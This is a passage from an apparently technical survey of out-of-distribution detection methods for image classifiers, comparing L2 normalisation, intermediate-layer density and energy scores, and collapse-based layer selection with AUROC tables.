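*Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) tests L2 normalisation in the DDU set-up. It reports accuracy and detection that match or exceed DDU's, in a small fraction of the training time. Like the prototype layer, normalisation provides no lower bound on distances, so the evidence for it is entirely experimental.

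### Reading an earlier layer

All the methods so far change how the network trains. Another option is to use features from earlier layers of a trained network, because collapse can only accumulate with depth. Two inputs with the same features at layer 10 have the same features at every later layer, but inputs that coincide at the last layer may still differ at layer 10.

Besides MIR, the 2020 paper by Postels and colleagues tested this idea without any regulariser. They fitted a mixture of five Gaussians per class to the features of different layers and used low density as the sign of novelty. For a ResNet-18, the AUROCs were:

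| Training data | OOD data | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

The first layer was better than the ensemble at recognising photographs of animals and vehicles, but was poor at detecting rotated house numbers. Early convolutional layers respond to small details such as edges, and rotation changes these much less than it changes the whole picture.

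The AUROC of 0.042 in the last row means that the density at the first layer was higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images in about 96% of pairs. The two datasets were easy to separate at that layer, but the density ranked them in the wrong order. Postels and colleagues connect this to a known failure of generative models, which can assign high density to unfamiliar images. Preventing collapse is therefore not enough if the score doesn't increase with novelty.

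*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) takes an established detector, the energy score of the logits, and applies the same formula to every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The score is −log Σ_i exp(a_i), where the a_i are the layer's outputs.

With the best hidden layer for each OOD dataset, average AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.903 on near-OOD data and from 0.912 to 0.960 on far-OOD data. For SVHN alone it rose from 0.918 to 0.985. These gains are an upper limit, because the researchers found the best layer using OOD labels, which a user without OOD data would not have. They also used the labels to decide whether high or low energy should count as novel, since the direction differed between layers.

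For unfamiliar classes, the best layers tended to be late ones, while several early layers also did well on corrupted images. Guglielmo and Masana found no single layer that was best throughout, so they tried combining the energies of all layers into one score:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with OOD labels | 0.903 | 0.960 |
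| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |
| All layers, distance to nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 0.818 | 0.862 |

On average, every combination did worse than the logits alone. The Mahalanobis version beat the logits on digits, house numbers and textures, but its AUROC was only 0.660 on CIFAR-100 and 0.637 on photographs of places. Adding layers brings in useful information but also a lot of irrelevant variation. Li and colleagues found the same problem with distances over all features.

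### Choosing the layer by neural collapse

Jimenez and Katzfuss choose the layer for their probabilistic skip connections without OOD data. For each layer of a trained network, they compute the within-class share of the variance, their measure of neural collapse, and the accuracy of a nearest-class-mean classifier. They select the most accurate layer whose share is above their cutoff of 0.2. For example, if three successive layers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and accuracies of 80%, 94% and 95%, they would select the second. If a layer's share is very close to the cutoff, they combine the layers on either side of the collapse.

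The accuracy requirement matters because early layers pass the collapse test easily. The requirement would probably exclude layers such as those where house numbers scored as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

The selected hidden layer of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 has 131,072 outputs, so a full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss instead compute covariances only within each channel, then compress the channels and the image positions separately. This adds two settings, the number of channel dimensions and the number of position dimensions to keep. They recommend the smallest values that leave the collapse measure and the accuracy nearly unchanged, and found that a wide range worked. They then fit one Gaussian per class for detection, as in DDU, and a new linear classifier for the predictions.

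They first compared a ResNet-50 with and without spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10. The variance share stayed above 0.2 until the final layer with spectral normalisation, but fell below 0.2 earlier without it. Spectral normalisation had this effect even with a bound of 3, which is too loose for the theorem to apply. In the ordinary network, some layers before the share fell below 0.2 were already about as accurate as the last one, so an earlier layer of that network had similar properties to the normalised one.

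Their detection test used Dirty-MNIST as the training data and FashionMNIST as the OOD data. They also measured how well the entropy of the predictions separated ambiguous digits from clear ones. The AUROCs were:

| Network | FashionMNIST | Ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 with a probabilistic skip connection | 0.99 | 0.93 |
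| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 with a probabilistic skip connection | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The skip connection matched spectral normalisation on FashionMNIST, but the unmodified ResNet-18 did too, so this test is too easy to show that the two methods are equivalent. The VGG-16 result is more informative because that network has no residual connections, which rules out DDU's usual approach. Using an earlier layer removed nearly all of VGG-16's errors without retraining.

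On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss measured only the quality of predictions on familiar images. The skip connection reduced a Wide ResNet's calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005, while spectral normalisation reduced it only to 0.022. Accuracy fell slightly, from 96.0% to 95.8%. But the network with the skip connection also had a new output layer that models uncertainty in its weights, and the one with spectral normalisation kept the ordinary layer. The better calibration may come from the new layer rather than from the choice of features.

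The rule has not been tested on the harder case of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the choice of layer made the largest difference in the 2020 experiments. It also measures collapse using only familiar images, so it gives no information about where a layer maps unfamiliar ones.

The alternatives compare as follows:

| Method | Retraining | Architectural change | Added settings | Evidence against distance-preserving methods |
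|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | Yes | Decoder during training | λ and the layer to reconstruct from | Slightly below SNGP and above DUQ in one comparison; below both, and below a plain network, in two others on CIFAR-10 |
| LDU | Yes | Prototype layer and a small error-predicting network | λ and the number of prototypes | Above SNGP by 2.7 and 0.5 points in two tests on CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
| DDAR | Yes | Prototype layer and DUQ's output layer | λ, the number of prototypes and DUQ's kernel settings | Above DUQ in all three tests; above SNGP by less than a point on images and level with it on text |
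| Feature-length normalisation | Yes | One normalisation step | None | As good as DDU or better, with much shorter training |
| Probabilistic skip connection | No | New output model on an earlier layer | Collapse cutoff and two projection sizes | Level with spectral normalisation on one easy test |
| Unconstrained hidden layer | No | Density or energy score on that layer | The layer and sometimes the direction of the score | No direct comparison; large gains over the logits only when OOD labels choose the layer |
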